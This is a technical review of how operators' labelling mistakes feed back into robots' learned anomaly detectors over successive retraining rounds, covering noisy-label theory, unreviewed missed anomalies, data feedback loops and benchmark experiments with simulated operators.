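# Human labelling in the loop and the spread of label errors in robots' learned anomaly detectors

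## How operators' judgements return to a robot's anomaly detector

Robots that patrol buildings, inspect tunnels or handle objects meet situations that their designers did not foresee. Many therefore carry an anomaly detector, a learned model that scores how unusual, or how close to failure, an observation or movement is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm goes to an operator, the person who reviews alarms, takes over from the robot or marks outcomes while the robot is in use. The operator's answer decides what the robot does next, and in some systems engineers also use the answers to update the detector before they send the robot out again. One cycle of deployment, labelling and model update is called a round.

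Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, complained that false alarms overload operators and erode their trust. They added that the usual remedy, adjusting the threshold, can suppress a rare true alarm. They suggested showing the operator every alert at first and training a simple model on the operator's dismissals, so that it would learn to suppress false alarms or "alarms that the operator deems unnecessary". These are not always the same alarms, and they differ more when the operator is tired, hurried or mistaken. Security researchers had already explored this approach, but nobody had yet seriously applied it in robotics.

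Engineers still have good reason to want this feedback, because a detector loses accuracy if nobody updates it. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test on cars that exchange data over a network. The detector's F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, dropped from 0.69 to 0.52 after a software update, and retraining with simulated human feedback raised it to 0.65. A program supplied the known correct answers in place of a person, so the recovery assumes an operator who never makes mistakes.

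### What counts as an anomaly

What counts as an anomaly depends on both the robot's body and its job. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of screws and bolts on a corridor floor, which can puncture the inflated tyres of a wheeled robot but don't matter to a drone or a legged robot. Similarly, a patrol robot should report a normally closed door that is open, while a delivery robot can ignore it unless it blocks the way. An operator who answers "normal" or "anomaly" therefore judges the scene for a particular robot on a particular mission. If someone copies a drone's image of screws, correctly labelled "normal", into the wheeled robot's training data, the label becomes wrong.

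Rarity alone does not show that something is wrong, either. Gupta and colleagues give an example from accounting, in which one organisation has a far higher income than all the others and pays far more tax. Both figures are extreme, but the ratio between them is ordinary, so an auditor who knows to check that ratio sees nothing wrong. Likewise, a robot can behave oddly very often without ever failing.

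Even the reference labels that researchers use to grade detectors depend on judgement. Mantegazza and colleagues judged for themselves which camera frames to call anomalous, and they excluded frames from their graded test set if the anomaly was hard to see at full resolution. An operator in service also receives such frames, for example of a thin wire that may be invisible until the robot is very close to it.

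### Novelty detectors and failure classifiers

A novelty detector is trained only on normal data and treats distance from that data as a sign of an anomaly. Mantegazza and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on normal images of corridors and tunnels, it reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score.

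The detector was graded by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal case; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The version that processed the whole frame at low resolution averaged 0.82 over three sets of images. It reached 0.95 on mist but only 0.48, about chance, on screws, which can puncture tyres. Small objects hardly change the whole image, so this kind of detector will tend to miss them.

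The term "anomaly detector" covers both novelty detectors and failure classifiers. A failure classifier learns from labelled examples of failures. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. Novelty is only a stand-in for error, so a novelty detector can miss a critical situation that looks familiar. Classifiers capture error patterns more accurately, but they need failures to learn from, and failures on a working robot can be catastrophic.

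In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) equipped a four-legged robot that reads industrial gauges with two video-prediction models, one trained on successful inspections and the other on failed ones. If a model's prediction error on a new run exceeds a limit the researchers set from earlier runs, the run is classed as unlike that model's group. A run unlike both groups counts as an anomaly. The system separated successes, known failures and anomalies with over 90% accuracy. Anomalies are the milder problem on this robot because glare or blur prevents any reading, whereas a known failure produces a wrong reading that could hide a dangerous pressure. A form with only two buttons would therefore make the operator combine two separate judgements, whether a run is unusual and whether it is dangerous.

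### One round, step by step

In his doctoral thesis, *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection*, Mantegazza (2024) took a tunnel-inspection drone's detector through the whole cycle and showed the steps clearly.

The detector gives each image a numerical score. Engineers first set the alarm threshold from normal images alone, since they may have no others yet. During the mission, the detector scores each frame and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. An expert then looks at selected frames and judges whether each one shows a hazard. The system stores these judgements, engineers retrain the detector on the enlarged dataset, and the drone flies again with the new version.

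In Mantegazza's demonstration, 750 hand-labelled frames raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76. He ran the cycle offline, on images that a partner company had recorded in a real outdoor tunnel, and does not report how many of the 750 labels were wrong. His selection step differs from plain alarm review because a program first picks frames far from the existing training data, then gives the expert the highest-scoring of those.

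The way labels are stored determines how long a labelling error affects the detector. Liu and colleagues keep the data from every round and train each new model on all of it, including the first human demonstrations. A wrong label stored in the first round therefore still affects the detector trained in the third, unless someone finds and removes it. Even a validated label, meaning one that an operator has given or confirmed, may be wrong.

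### Where the labels come from and what they change

Labels reach the store by three routes. In alarm review, an operator confirms or dismisses what the detector flagged. The aqueduct drone of Mantegazza and colleagues, for example, turns back when something looks odd so that its operators can tell it to ignore a harmless sight on later flights. In a takeover, the operator takes control, and the system infers an intervention label from that moment, usually by marking the seconds before it as failure. In outcome marking, someone sorts whole runs into successes and failures afterwards. Ho and colleagues sorted their gauge videos in a similar way, but as researchers preparing data, not as operators on shift.

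Either a person watches the robot all the time and takes over at will, or the robot decides when to call for help. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) takes the second approach, using a general-purpose model to estimate how well the task is progressing and to trigger a request for help when progress falters. People then have to watch much less, but they judge only the moments the detector selects.

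A label can then change any of four things:

- The threshold: Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use expert answers to move the alarm line and leave the scoring alone.
- A store of normal examples: Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, add the features of a wrongly flagged factory image to the detector's library of normal appearance.
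- The weights of an existing detector: Mantegazza adds a few labelled anomalies to the training of a novelty detector that otherwise sees only normal images.
- A retrained classifier: Liu and colleagues fit their failure classifier afresh on the pooled labels of all rounds.

In the library method, a reviewer's judgement can change the detector directly. Abbas and colleagues' detector cuts each image into 784 patches and compares every patch with the nine most similar entries in the library. The image's score is the distance of its worst-fitting patch. When the reviewer calls a flagged image normal, the basic version of the method copies all 784 patches into the library, so similar images then score lower. The system also recomputes its threshold after every correction. If the reviewer was wrong, the library now includes the defect's patches as examples of normal, and the next defect of that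 sort will have close neighbours there.

Mantegazza's method works from the other side. Call L(x) the score that the detector gives an image x: the less probable the image under the learned picture of normality, the higher L. Ordinary training pushes L(n) down for normal images n. Mantegazza adds a second term for labelled anomalies a, so that training minimises

L(n) + λ · max(0, γ + L(n) − L(a)).

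The second term is zero once the anomaly's score exceeds the normal image's by at least the margin γ. Until then, it pushes the two scores apart, with a strength set by λ. On his corridor images, adding this term raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80, and as few as 64 anomalous frames were enough to reach 0.75. The method is attractive because a few labels can improve a detector trained on many thousands of normal images. A few wrong labels would presumably affect it too, though his experiments used carefully curated ones.

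A detector that learns only from normal examples is harmed most when the operator labels an anomaly as normal. If the operator labels a normal image as anomalous, the detector loses one useful example and little else. A classifier, or a novelty detector with Mantegazza's extra term, trains on both kinds of mislabelled image.

### Two wrong answers and a silence

An operator who calls a real anomaly normal makes a wrong dismissal, and one who calls a normal case an anomaly makes a wrong confirmation. A missed anomaly is a real anomaly for which the detector raises no alarm, so the operator has no chance to label it. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a detector trained on 3,700 camera frames monitored a robot arm as it reached for a door handle. With its threshold at the value the researchers had found best, the detector detected a hand in the way but raised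 no alarm when the arm collided with the handle.

Under one-sided review, operators see only alarms, so cases without an alarm never get a human label. This arrangement is natural, since a detector is meant to spare people from watching uneventful footage. It also extends to takeovers. On Liu and colleagues' robots, a person monitored everything during the first round, and after that the error predictor triggered requests for human attention.

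In an invented example, a patrol robot takes 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) show a real anomaly. The detector catches 90% of the anomalies and flags 5% of the 9,900 normal images, which makes 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. The operator reviews all 585 and makes few mistakes, wrongly dismissing 10% of the true alarms and wrongly confirming 2% of the false ones.

| What happens to the image | Real anomalies | Normal images | Share mislabelled |
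|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, operator confirms | 81 | about 10 | about 11% |
| Alarm, operator dismisses | 9 | about 485 | about 1.8% |
| No alarm, nobody looks | 10 | 9,405 | no human label |

About one in nine of the anomalies the operator confirms is a false alarm, even though she judges 98% of the false alarms correctly. False alarms outnumber true ones by more than five to one, so a small error rate on false alarms produces about as many wrong labels as a larger error rate on true ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the totals. She confirms about 91 alarms, and the actual number of true alarms is 90, so a supervisor who compared only those two numbers would think she had done well.

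A far smaller share of the dismissed set is mislabelled. But if the engineers treat as normal every image that she did not confirm as an anomaly, including the unflagged ones, those roughly 9,900 images will contain 19 real anomalies (9 that she wrongly dismissed and 10 that nobody saw). The contamination, meaning the share of real anomalies in data that the model treats as normal, is then only about 0.2%, but those 19 images are almost a fifth of all the anomalies that the robot met. How much they harm later rounds depends on how the update uses them.

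No amount of care on her part recovers the 10 missed anomalies. Someone has to look at images that raised no alarm. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, build this into the loop: a human labels every flagged input and also a random share p of the unflagged ones, and each anomaly that turns up in the random share counts 1/p times, to stand for those that the sample left out. Their system then updates both the scoring model and the threshold. (Readers who consult the paper should know that its "false positive" is an unusual input that passes as normal, which is a missed anomaly in the terms used here.)

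Checking a random 1% of the patrol robot's unflagged images would add 94 images per round to the operator's work. On average, the operator would find one missed anomaly every ten rounds, or about one per 940 images. The operator could still use these checks to estimate how much the detector misses, but this takes many rounds when anomalies are rare. Yamada and colleagues prove that their method keeps the miss rate below a chosen limit as long as conditions stay stable. The proof uses the same symbol for the true label and the human's answer, so it does not cover operator mistakes.

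### Telling whether a round has helped

Images that an operator has reviewed are unsuitable for testing the updated detector. Once they enter the library or the training data, Abbas and colleagues warn, testing on them pushes the AUROC towards 1.0 through memorisation alone. Engineers instead need a held-out set of labelled cases that never enter any model update. This set has to contain unflagged images as well as alarms, or the test will leave out missed anomalies, as the operator's review does. Its labels need a better source than one quick look by the same operator, since a detector that reproduces her mistakes would score well on a test that contains them.

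AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks cases, so an update that changes only the threshold leaves it unchanged, even if the robot now raises half as many alarms and misses twice as many anomalies. Evaluating such an update requires counting the misses and false alarms at the threshold the robot uses.

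## What theory says about wrong labels over successive rounds

A classifier trained on an operator's answers learns to predict those answers, including the wrong ones. Learning theory describes exactly how this affects the alarms after a single round, under one strong assumption about how the operator errs. There are fewer results for several rounds, where the detector also determines what the operator sees, and their assumptions fit working robots less well.

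### How wrong labels move the alarm

Let a be the fraction of real anomalies that the operator wrongly dismisses, and b the fraction of normal cases that she wrongly confirms as anomalies. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, which means that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Every real anomaly then has the same chance of being wrongly dismissed, whether it is a fallen beam or a thin wire.

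Write p(x) for the true probability that a case with appearance x is an anomaly. The operator can arrive at the label "anomaly" in two ways: by confirming a real anomaly, with probability (1 − a) · p(x), or by wrongly confirming a normal case, with probability b · (1 − p(x)). The sum is what a classifier learns from her labels, given enough of them:

q(x) = (1 − a − b) · p(x) + b.

Suppose the robot raises an alarm when the learned probability q(x) exceeds one half. In terms of the true probability, the alarm then sounds only when

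p(x) > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b).

If the two error rates are equal, the right-hand side is still 0.5, so an operator who mislabels 20% of the anomalies and 20% of the normal cases does not change the rule. If a second operator has a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the right-hand side becomes 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71, and the robot stops reporting cases that have a 60% or 70% chance of being anomalies. Where anomalies are rare, the second operator mislabels only about 2% of all cases, but only her labels distort the alarm rule.

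As long as a + b is below 1, q(x) rises whenever p(x) rises, so the detector still ranks cases correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) concludes that the only practical difficulty is finding the right threshold. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it will not reveal the shift.

That holds with unlimited data. With limited data, noise also makes each label less informative. Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the main term for the error due to limited data is proportional to 1/(1 − a − b). For the operator with a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, this factor is about 1.5, and offsetting it typically takes a little over twice as many labels.

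Engineers who know a and b can undo the shift by moving the alarm line on the learned probability from 0.5 to (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.36 in the example. Alternatively, they can leave the line at 0.5 and, during training, give errors a weight of 0.64 on cases labelled "anomaly" and 0.36 on cases labelled "normal". On artificial data, the corrected methods of Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

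In practice nobody knows a and b exactly, so the paper recommends trying several values of the weight and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the operator also labelled that data, the uncorrected setting will look best, so the correction needs at least a small set of labels from a better source.

The figure of 0.71 also depends on setting the alarm line at one half, and safety alarms are rarely set that high. If engineers want an alarm whenever the true probability of an anomaly exceeds some lower value t, the actual line becomes (t − b)/(1 − a − b). With t = 0.10, the operator who wrongly dismisses 30% of anomalies moves the line only from 0.10 to 0.12. Wrong confirmations now have a larger effect. An operator with b = 0.05 and no wrong dismissals roughly halves the line, to 0.05, and at b = 0.10 the robot raises an alarm whenever there is any chance of an anomaly. *Cost-Sensitive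 Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to problems where one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, as is the case on nearly every robot.

### When mistakes depend on the image

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) treats class-conditional noise, where the error rate depends only on the true class, as a very special case of noise that varies from one input to the next. Operators' mistakes probably don't fit this special case. Even the standard example of class-dependent errors fits it poorly. Mots'oehli and Baek (2023), in *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise*, describe annotators who occasionally label a large cat as a small dog. These annotators mislabel large cats in particular, so the error rate depends on the picture as well as the class.

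When a and b vary with x, the formula for q(x) still holds at each x, but the classifier may no longer rank images by their true probability of showing an anomaly. For example, if images of a thin wire across a corridor have a 90% chance of showing a real hazard, and the operator overlooks 70% of such hazards, then with b = 0.02 the classifier learns a probability of 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.02, or about 0.27. For an open door with a 60% chance of being a real anomaly, which she overlooks only 5% of the time, the learned probability is about 0.58 with the same b. The detector therefore ranks the door above the wire. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because any threshold low enough to flag the wire also flags everything ranked between the two.

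If the two error rates are equal to each other for every image and stay below one half, the learned probability lies on the same side of one half as the true one, even if the rates vary between images. Wrong labels can then change how the detector ranks images, but not which images raise an alarm at a threshold of one half. However, there is no obvious reason why an operator would be as likely to overlook a wire as to report one that isn't there.

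Labelling errors can also depend on the detector's score. An operator who sees the score and is swayed by it (automation bias) will wrongly dismiss mostly low-scoring anomalies and wrongly confirm mostly high-scoring normal cases. Her labels then match the detector's output more often than correct labels would, and retraining on them moves the detector back towards its earlier predictions.

### The mistakes that nobody sees

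Under one-sided review, a person sees false alarms and can correct them, but doesn't see the anomalies the detector misses. Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. A sorter learns to recognise bad apples by sight and can check a guess only by biting into the apple, which she does only when it looks bad. She discovers her mistake when she bites into a good apple, but not when she sells a bad one. She can therefore become very good at avoiding unnecessary bites without getting any better at finding the bad apples that look fine.

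Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for the wider problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge has released him. However much data we have from the selected cases, we can't tell what happened in the others without a further assumption. The patrol robot in the previous section's invented example could have raised the same 90 true alarms whether it had missed 10 anomalies or 810.

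One way to model the missing labels is as ordinary label noise. Natarajan and colleagues note that learning from positive and unlabelled examples fits their framework, with a much larger than b. On the patrol robot, storing every unflagged image as normal left 19 of the 100 anomalies labelled normal, so a is in effect 0.19. Normal images are rarely labelled as anomalies, since that takes both a false alarm and a wrong confirmation, so b is close to zero. With these values, the formula moves an alarm threshold of one half to about 0.62.

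This calculation overestimates the detector's performance, because misses are concentrated in the kinds of anomaly that it already scores badly, such as small objects on the floor. If a kind of anomaly never triggers an alarm, every example enters the store labelled as normal, so a(x) = 1. If b is zero, the detector learns a probability q(x) of zero, whatever the true danger, so retraining makes it certain that these anomalies are normal.

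Most work on active learning, in which a model selects the cases that people should label, assumes that the labels are correct, according to Mots'oehli and Baek. Selection can itself raise the error rate, because a program that picks out hard or unfamiliar cases sends the operator more of the images that people mislabel. Error rates measured on random samples may therefore be lower than her error rate on the selected images.

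### From one round to many

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how much the effect of wrong labels depends on what engineers do with the images that raised no alarm.

Let m be the miss rate, the share of real anomalies that the detector misses. With clean labels, it would be c = 10%. The operator wrongly dismisses a = 10% of the true alarms. Let g be the detector's sensitivity to contamination. If the share of anomalies stored as normal rises by one percentage point, the next miss rate rises by g points. With g = 0.5, storing a fifth of all anomalies as normal adds 10 points to the next miss rate.

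If the engineers store images without an alarm as normal, both the missed and the wrongly dismissed anomalies enter the training data:

next m = c + g · (m + a(1 − m)).

If they discard those images, only the wrong dismissals do:

next m = c + g · a(1 − m).

Starting from a miss rate of 10%, the model gives these results.

| Images without an alarm | Wrong dismissals | g | Miss rate after 1 update | After 3 updates | In the long run |
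|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as normal | 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 26% | 27% |
| Stored as normal | 10% | 0.8 | 25% | 44% | 64% |
| Stored as normal | none | 0.8 | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| Discarded | 10% | 0.5 | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Discarded | 10% | 0.8 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Discarded | none | 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the engineers store unflagged images as normal, each round's misses help cause the next round's, but discarding those images removes this feedback and the miss rate settles almost at once. At g = 0.8, storing them leads to a miss rate of 50% even with a perfect operator, while discarding them leads to 17% with an operator who makes mistakes. Even if the operator wrongly dismissed half of all true alarms, the miss rate would end at about 36% with discarding. Changing what the software stores would therefore reduce misses more here than training the operator better.

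Random checks of unflagged images help little if engineers use them only to correct individual labels. Checking 1% of the images lowers the worst figure in the table from 64% to about 63%. The checks are more useful for measuring the miss rate, or when combined with the weighting that Yamada and colleagues use.

The model leaves out a lot. Most importantly, g is a guess and would differ between detectors. It might be close to zero for a novelty detector trained on many thousands of images, because a few anomalies would hardly change what it learns as normal. It could be much higher for a library detector like that of Abbas and colleagues, where a single wrong dismissal may hide the next defect of the same kind. If g reached 0.9, the detector would eventually miss every anomaly under the storing rule.

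The model also leaves out wrong confirmations, which can push the alarm line the other way, and any benefit the detector gets from anomalies that the operator labels correctly. It treats all anomalies alike, although a real detector may miss one kind every time and another never. The equations also ignore that discarding unflagged images gives the detector fewer examples of how normal scenes change with the season or the lighting, which may gradually raise c. Finally, the detector in the model retrains on the latest round alone. If the engineers pool data from all rounds, the miss rate approaches the same long-run value, but much more slowly, unless correct labels keep arriving from another source.

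### Models that train on their own labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) prove a result about that last condition. They study models that train on internet data, some of it labelled by earlier versions of the same models. They mention that Google researchers had started to watermark a translation system's output so that the system would not learn from its own translations.

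In Taori and Hashimoto's setting, an initial model trains on human labels only. Each round then adds h new cases with human labels and k new cases labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on all the cases so far. (The paper writes m instead of h, but here m is the miss rate.) They track one summary of the model's behaviour, such as the share of images it calls "dog", and ask how far it can drift from the share in the human labels.

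Their bound needs one property of the training procedure: the share in the model's predictions must differ from the share in its training labels by at most δ, and this must hold for whatever labels it trains on. If δ also doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, the drift never exceeds

δ · (h + k) / h,

no matter how many rounds go by. A balance argument shows where this comes from. Suppose the pooled labels have drifted by D. The next model is off by at most D + δ and passes this on to its k labels, while the h human labels carry no drift. The pool stops moving when the new batch is off by D on average, so that k(D + δ) = (h + k)D. This gives D = kδ/h, and the model itself is then off by D + δ, which is the bound.

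Fresh human labels keep the drift finite. The bound is 2δ if people supply half the labels in each new batch and 5δ if they supply a fifth, but there is no bound without human labels.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. In the mildest, half of all images showed dogs, and the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. The share of images that the model classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Overall accuracy improved at the same time because the model had more data, so a team that watched only accuracy would have missed the small but growing bias.

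The results were much worse on the second task, in which the model had to label who was doing what in photographs. For the activities under study, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this share had risen to 97% when 80% of the labels were machine-made, and to 95% when half were. With δ at about 20 points, the bound no longer ruled out any outcome.

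The outcome depends on how a model handles cases it cannot tell apart. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of images that could show a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset where two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will call all of them nurses and so raise the proportion of nurses in the next dataset, while a model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the proportion stable. In their third task, text generation, the number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds with a method close to random sampling. With a method that searches for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical bound.

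A robot that stores unflagged images as normal behaves like the model that always picks the more likely label. If 30% of the images from a dark stairwell show a hazard that the detector cannot make out, the robot stores all of those images as normal. Assigning labels at random in the right proportion would keep the overall share of hazards correct, but it would still mislabel individual images, so it would not help protect people on the stairs.

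The bound itself is harder to apply to robots. The theorem requires the human-labelled cases to be a random sample of everything the model processes, and alarms are not a random sample. A team could meet this condition by sending a random 1% of all images to a person, but then (h + k)/h is 100. If δ is a tenth of a percentage point, the bound allows the share of images that the detector flags as anomalous to drift by 10 points. When only 1% of images show an anomaly, a detector that never flags anything is off by one point, so the bound is too weak to rule it out.

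The theorem also takes the human labels as its reference. If people make systematic mistakes, it limits how far the model drifts from their labels, but not how far those labels are from the truth. Suppose an operator reviews every image, wrongly dismissing 10% of anomalies and wrongly confirming 2% of normal cases as anomalies. If 1% of the images are anomalous, she would label 2.9% as anomalous. Plenty of fresh labels from her would keep the share of images the detector flags near 2.9%.

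### Robots that learn how much to do alone

Some robots use operators' judgements to learn when to act without help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced a planning model for this, proved that it converges, and tested it on simulated robots and vehicles. This is one of the few cases in which theorists have analysed human feedback and a robot's later behaviour as one loop, though the model is not an anomaly detector.

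Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, describe a version with four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person carries out the action. At the second, the robot asks for approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person stands ready to override it, and at the highest, it acts alone. The robot uses past approvals, disapprovals and overrides to estimate how the operator will respond to each action in each situation. A planner uses these estimates to choose the level with the lowest expected cost, within limits that the designers set.

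In this theory, the robot's competence is the level of autonomy it would choose if it knew the operator's response probabilities exactly. The convergence proof assumes that the robot's estimates approach those probabilities as feedback accumulates. Under that assumption, the planner's choices approach the competence level. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) note in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* that the original model assumes a single operator who is perfectly consistent and perfectly safe.

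The proof still holds if the operator occasionally slips at random. Suppose the operator picks "approve" or "disapprove" at random 5% of the time, and otherwise always approves a certain crossing. The robot will see 97.5% approvals, and its estimate of the approval rate will settle at that figure. The proof works because this rate is stable, although the optimal level may differ between a slightly erratic operator and a steady one.

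Consistent feedback can also look inconsistent to a robot that can't detect what the operator is responding to. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows only whether a door is closed. If the operator approves light doors and refuses heavy ones, the robot may see half approvals and half refusals for what seems to be the same situation. Its estimate still converges, but to an average that matches neither kind of door. With an even split, the robot asks for more help than it needs. If nine doors in ten were light, it would see 90% approvals and might come to treat the heavy ones as safe.

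Their remedy is to look for places where feedback seems random and add whichever unused sensor feature best explains that feedback. They simulated a delivery robot on a campus, with feedback that was random 5% of the time. When its tasks varied, the robot with this improvement learned to choose the right level in nearly all situations. In a second experiment, the robot repeated a single task. The standard version chose correctly in fewer than 40% of the situations it had visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the improved version. The improved version did not learn about crosswalks in this experiment, because its route contained only one.

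The method treats inconsistent answers from the operator as a sign that the robot lacks information about the world, but sometimes the missing information is about the operator herself. If she gets careless late in a shift and the robot has a clock, the time of day will predict her answers quite well, and the robot could learn that risky crossings are acceptable at night.

The proof fails if the operator's behaviour keeps changing, because the estimates then have no fixed probabilities to approach. A change of staff has a similar effect. Mahmud and colleagues describe a robot that can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice. An expert operator can steer it across safely but an apprentice can't, and each is on duty half the time. The original model does not distinguish between the two, so it estimates that human help works on ice about half the time, and the robot always heads for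 a destination worth a tenth as much.

The extended model tracks who is on duty and in what condition, and it keeps the convergence guarantee. It assumes that the robot can observe the operator's condition, including whether she is tired. That assumption may be reasonable for a duty roster and a network connection, but it is optimistic for fatigue.

The same problem can arise when a detector trains on labels from several people. Suppose one operator wrongly dismisses 5% of anomalies and another 55%. If the images are split evenly and at random between them, the labels are equivalent to those of a single operator who wrongly dismisses 30%, and the correction for class-conditional noise still applies. If the second operator works nights, however, the error rate depends on the image, and the detector becomes less sensitive to anomalies that occur in the dark.

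Basich and colleagues' convergence proof still holds when the operator is consistently wrong. They define competence by the operator's responses, so it depends partly on what she believes the robot can do. If she always approves a crossing that the robot cannot make safely, the robot converges to crossing with less supervision, as the theorem implies. Basich and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the operator understands the robot well enough to stop any action it would fail at.

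Once the robot acts alone in some situation, people no longer approve or override its actions there, so mistakenly letting it act alone cuts off the feedback that could reverse that decision. A team can make the same mistake before the first deployment. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) warn in *Competence-Aware Systems* that developers can overestimate a robot's capability from early tests, even when they mean to be cautious.

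## Benchmark experiments with simulated operators

How far wrong labels spread depends on how strongly each label changes the detector. The small model in the previous section used a guess for this number. To measure it, researchers need to run the same loop many times and change one thing at a time. People are slow and expensive for this, and they remember images they have seen before, so researchers usually replace the operator with a program. For each test image, the program looks up whether the benchmark labels it normal or anomalous and returns that label as the operator's answer. In a few experiments, the program also gives wrong answers at a fixed rate.

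If a simulated operator's answers are always right, any gain or loss comes from the update method, so the experiment measures how well the method can work with perfect feedback. It can't show which images people get wrong, whether they tire, or whether an alarm sways their judgement. Adding random errors only partly imitates human error, because people's mistakes depend on the image. Most of the benchmarks also come from outside robotics and contain factory photographs, everyday pictures or simulated engine data.

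### Correcting a library of normal images

Abbas and colleagues tested their library method on MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, from toothbrushes to leather. A fixed network, trained on everyday photographs, converts each of an image's 784 patches into 1,536 numbers. The library starts with 1% of the patches from normal training images (470 patches for toothbrushes), chosen to leave no large gaps in coverage. An image's score is the average distance from its worst-fitting patch to the nine nearest library entries.

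When the operator calls an image normal, the recommended version uses a novelty gate, which adds only the patches whose distance to the nearest library entry exceeds a limit, rather than every patch. The limit is the median of that distance over the patches of the normal images available for review. The gate admitted an average of 65 patches per correction on tiles, which the library already covered well, and 271 on metal nuts. When the operator reports a missed defect, the method deletes the five library entries nearest to the image's most isolated patch, so that similar patches will score higher.

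For each category, the researchers split the test images at random into a review pool (70%) and a held-out set (30%), and repeated this 20 times. In each round, the program drew one image that the detector had misclassified, supplied the correct label, updated the library and rescored the held-out images. A run ended after 30 rounds or when no errors remained. In a second experiment, the library started from only ten normal images (78 patches), and runs could last up to 90 rounds.

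The table gives the average AUROC on held-out images for six of the 15 categories.

| Category | Full library, before | After, no gate | After, with gate | Ten-image library, before | After, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.732 | 0.904 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.677 | 0.927 |
| Zipper | 0.877 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.750 | 0.864 |
| Screw | 0.870 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.467 | 0.671 |
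| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.579 | 0.791 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.681 | 0.719 |

With a full library and the gate, results improved significantly for the first four categories, got significantly worse for grid, and changed little for the other ten. The gate made the method much safer, since without it results also got significantly worse for pills, tiles and transistors.

Corrections helped more when the library started small. Twelve of the 15 categories improved significantly and none got significantly worse. In the 11 categories where the ten-image library started well behind the full one, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. In most categories, the corrected small library still fell short of the full one. Corrections closed only 37% of the gap for capsules, and the score for screws was still 0.671 after 90 reviews. Abbas and colleagues' summary that "ten samples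 plus corrections outperform hundreds of samples without them" is therefore too broad, though it is clearly true of metal nuts.

The toothbrush figures also come from few images. Each held-out set contains about four normal toothbrushes and nine defective ones, and the change on a single split ranged from −0.03 to +0.31. Averaging over 20 splits makes the result more stable, but all the splits use the same 42 images, so they are not independent tests.

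### How much the answer key contributes

The program also uses the answer key to choose what to review, drawing only from the detector's mistakes. A person reviewing alarms would have to look at the correct ones too and, under one-sided review, would never see the missed defects. The alarm threshold depends partly on the key, since the threshold is the score that 90% of the pool's normal images stay below. It can drop after each correction, and another normal image then raises an alarm.

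On toothbrushes, the review pool contains about eight normal images, and the program corrected an average of 7.6 of them. The loop therefore added nearly all the normal images, which explains why its final AUROC of 0.972 almost equals the 0.974 that the researchers got by adding all of them at once. They report that the loop needed about 13 labels, less than half of the roughly 29 needed to label the whole pool. The reduction would probably be smaller in a factory or on a robot, where someone first has to separate the false alarms from the true ones.

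### Only the "normal" answers helped

To find out which corrections produced the gain on toothbrushes, Abbas and colleagues repeated the runs, correcting one type of error at a time. Correcting only false alarms gave the same final result as the full loop on all 20 splits. Correcting only missed defects left the AUROC unchanged on 13 splits and lowered the average from 0.826 to 0.814.

Two changes meant to make the "defect" answers more useful both backfired. The first aimed the deletions at the patch that had set the image's score. In a single toothbrush test, this lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.55, because the deleted entries had also kept the scores of normal images low. The second change added a library of confirmed defects, which lowered the AUROC by 0.23 on pills and 0.30 on screws and made no clear difference on cables.

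With this method, random checks of unflagged images would still measure how many anomalies the detector misses, but the anomalies found in these checks would not help it detect others.

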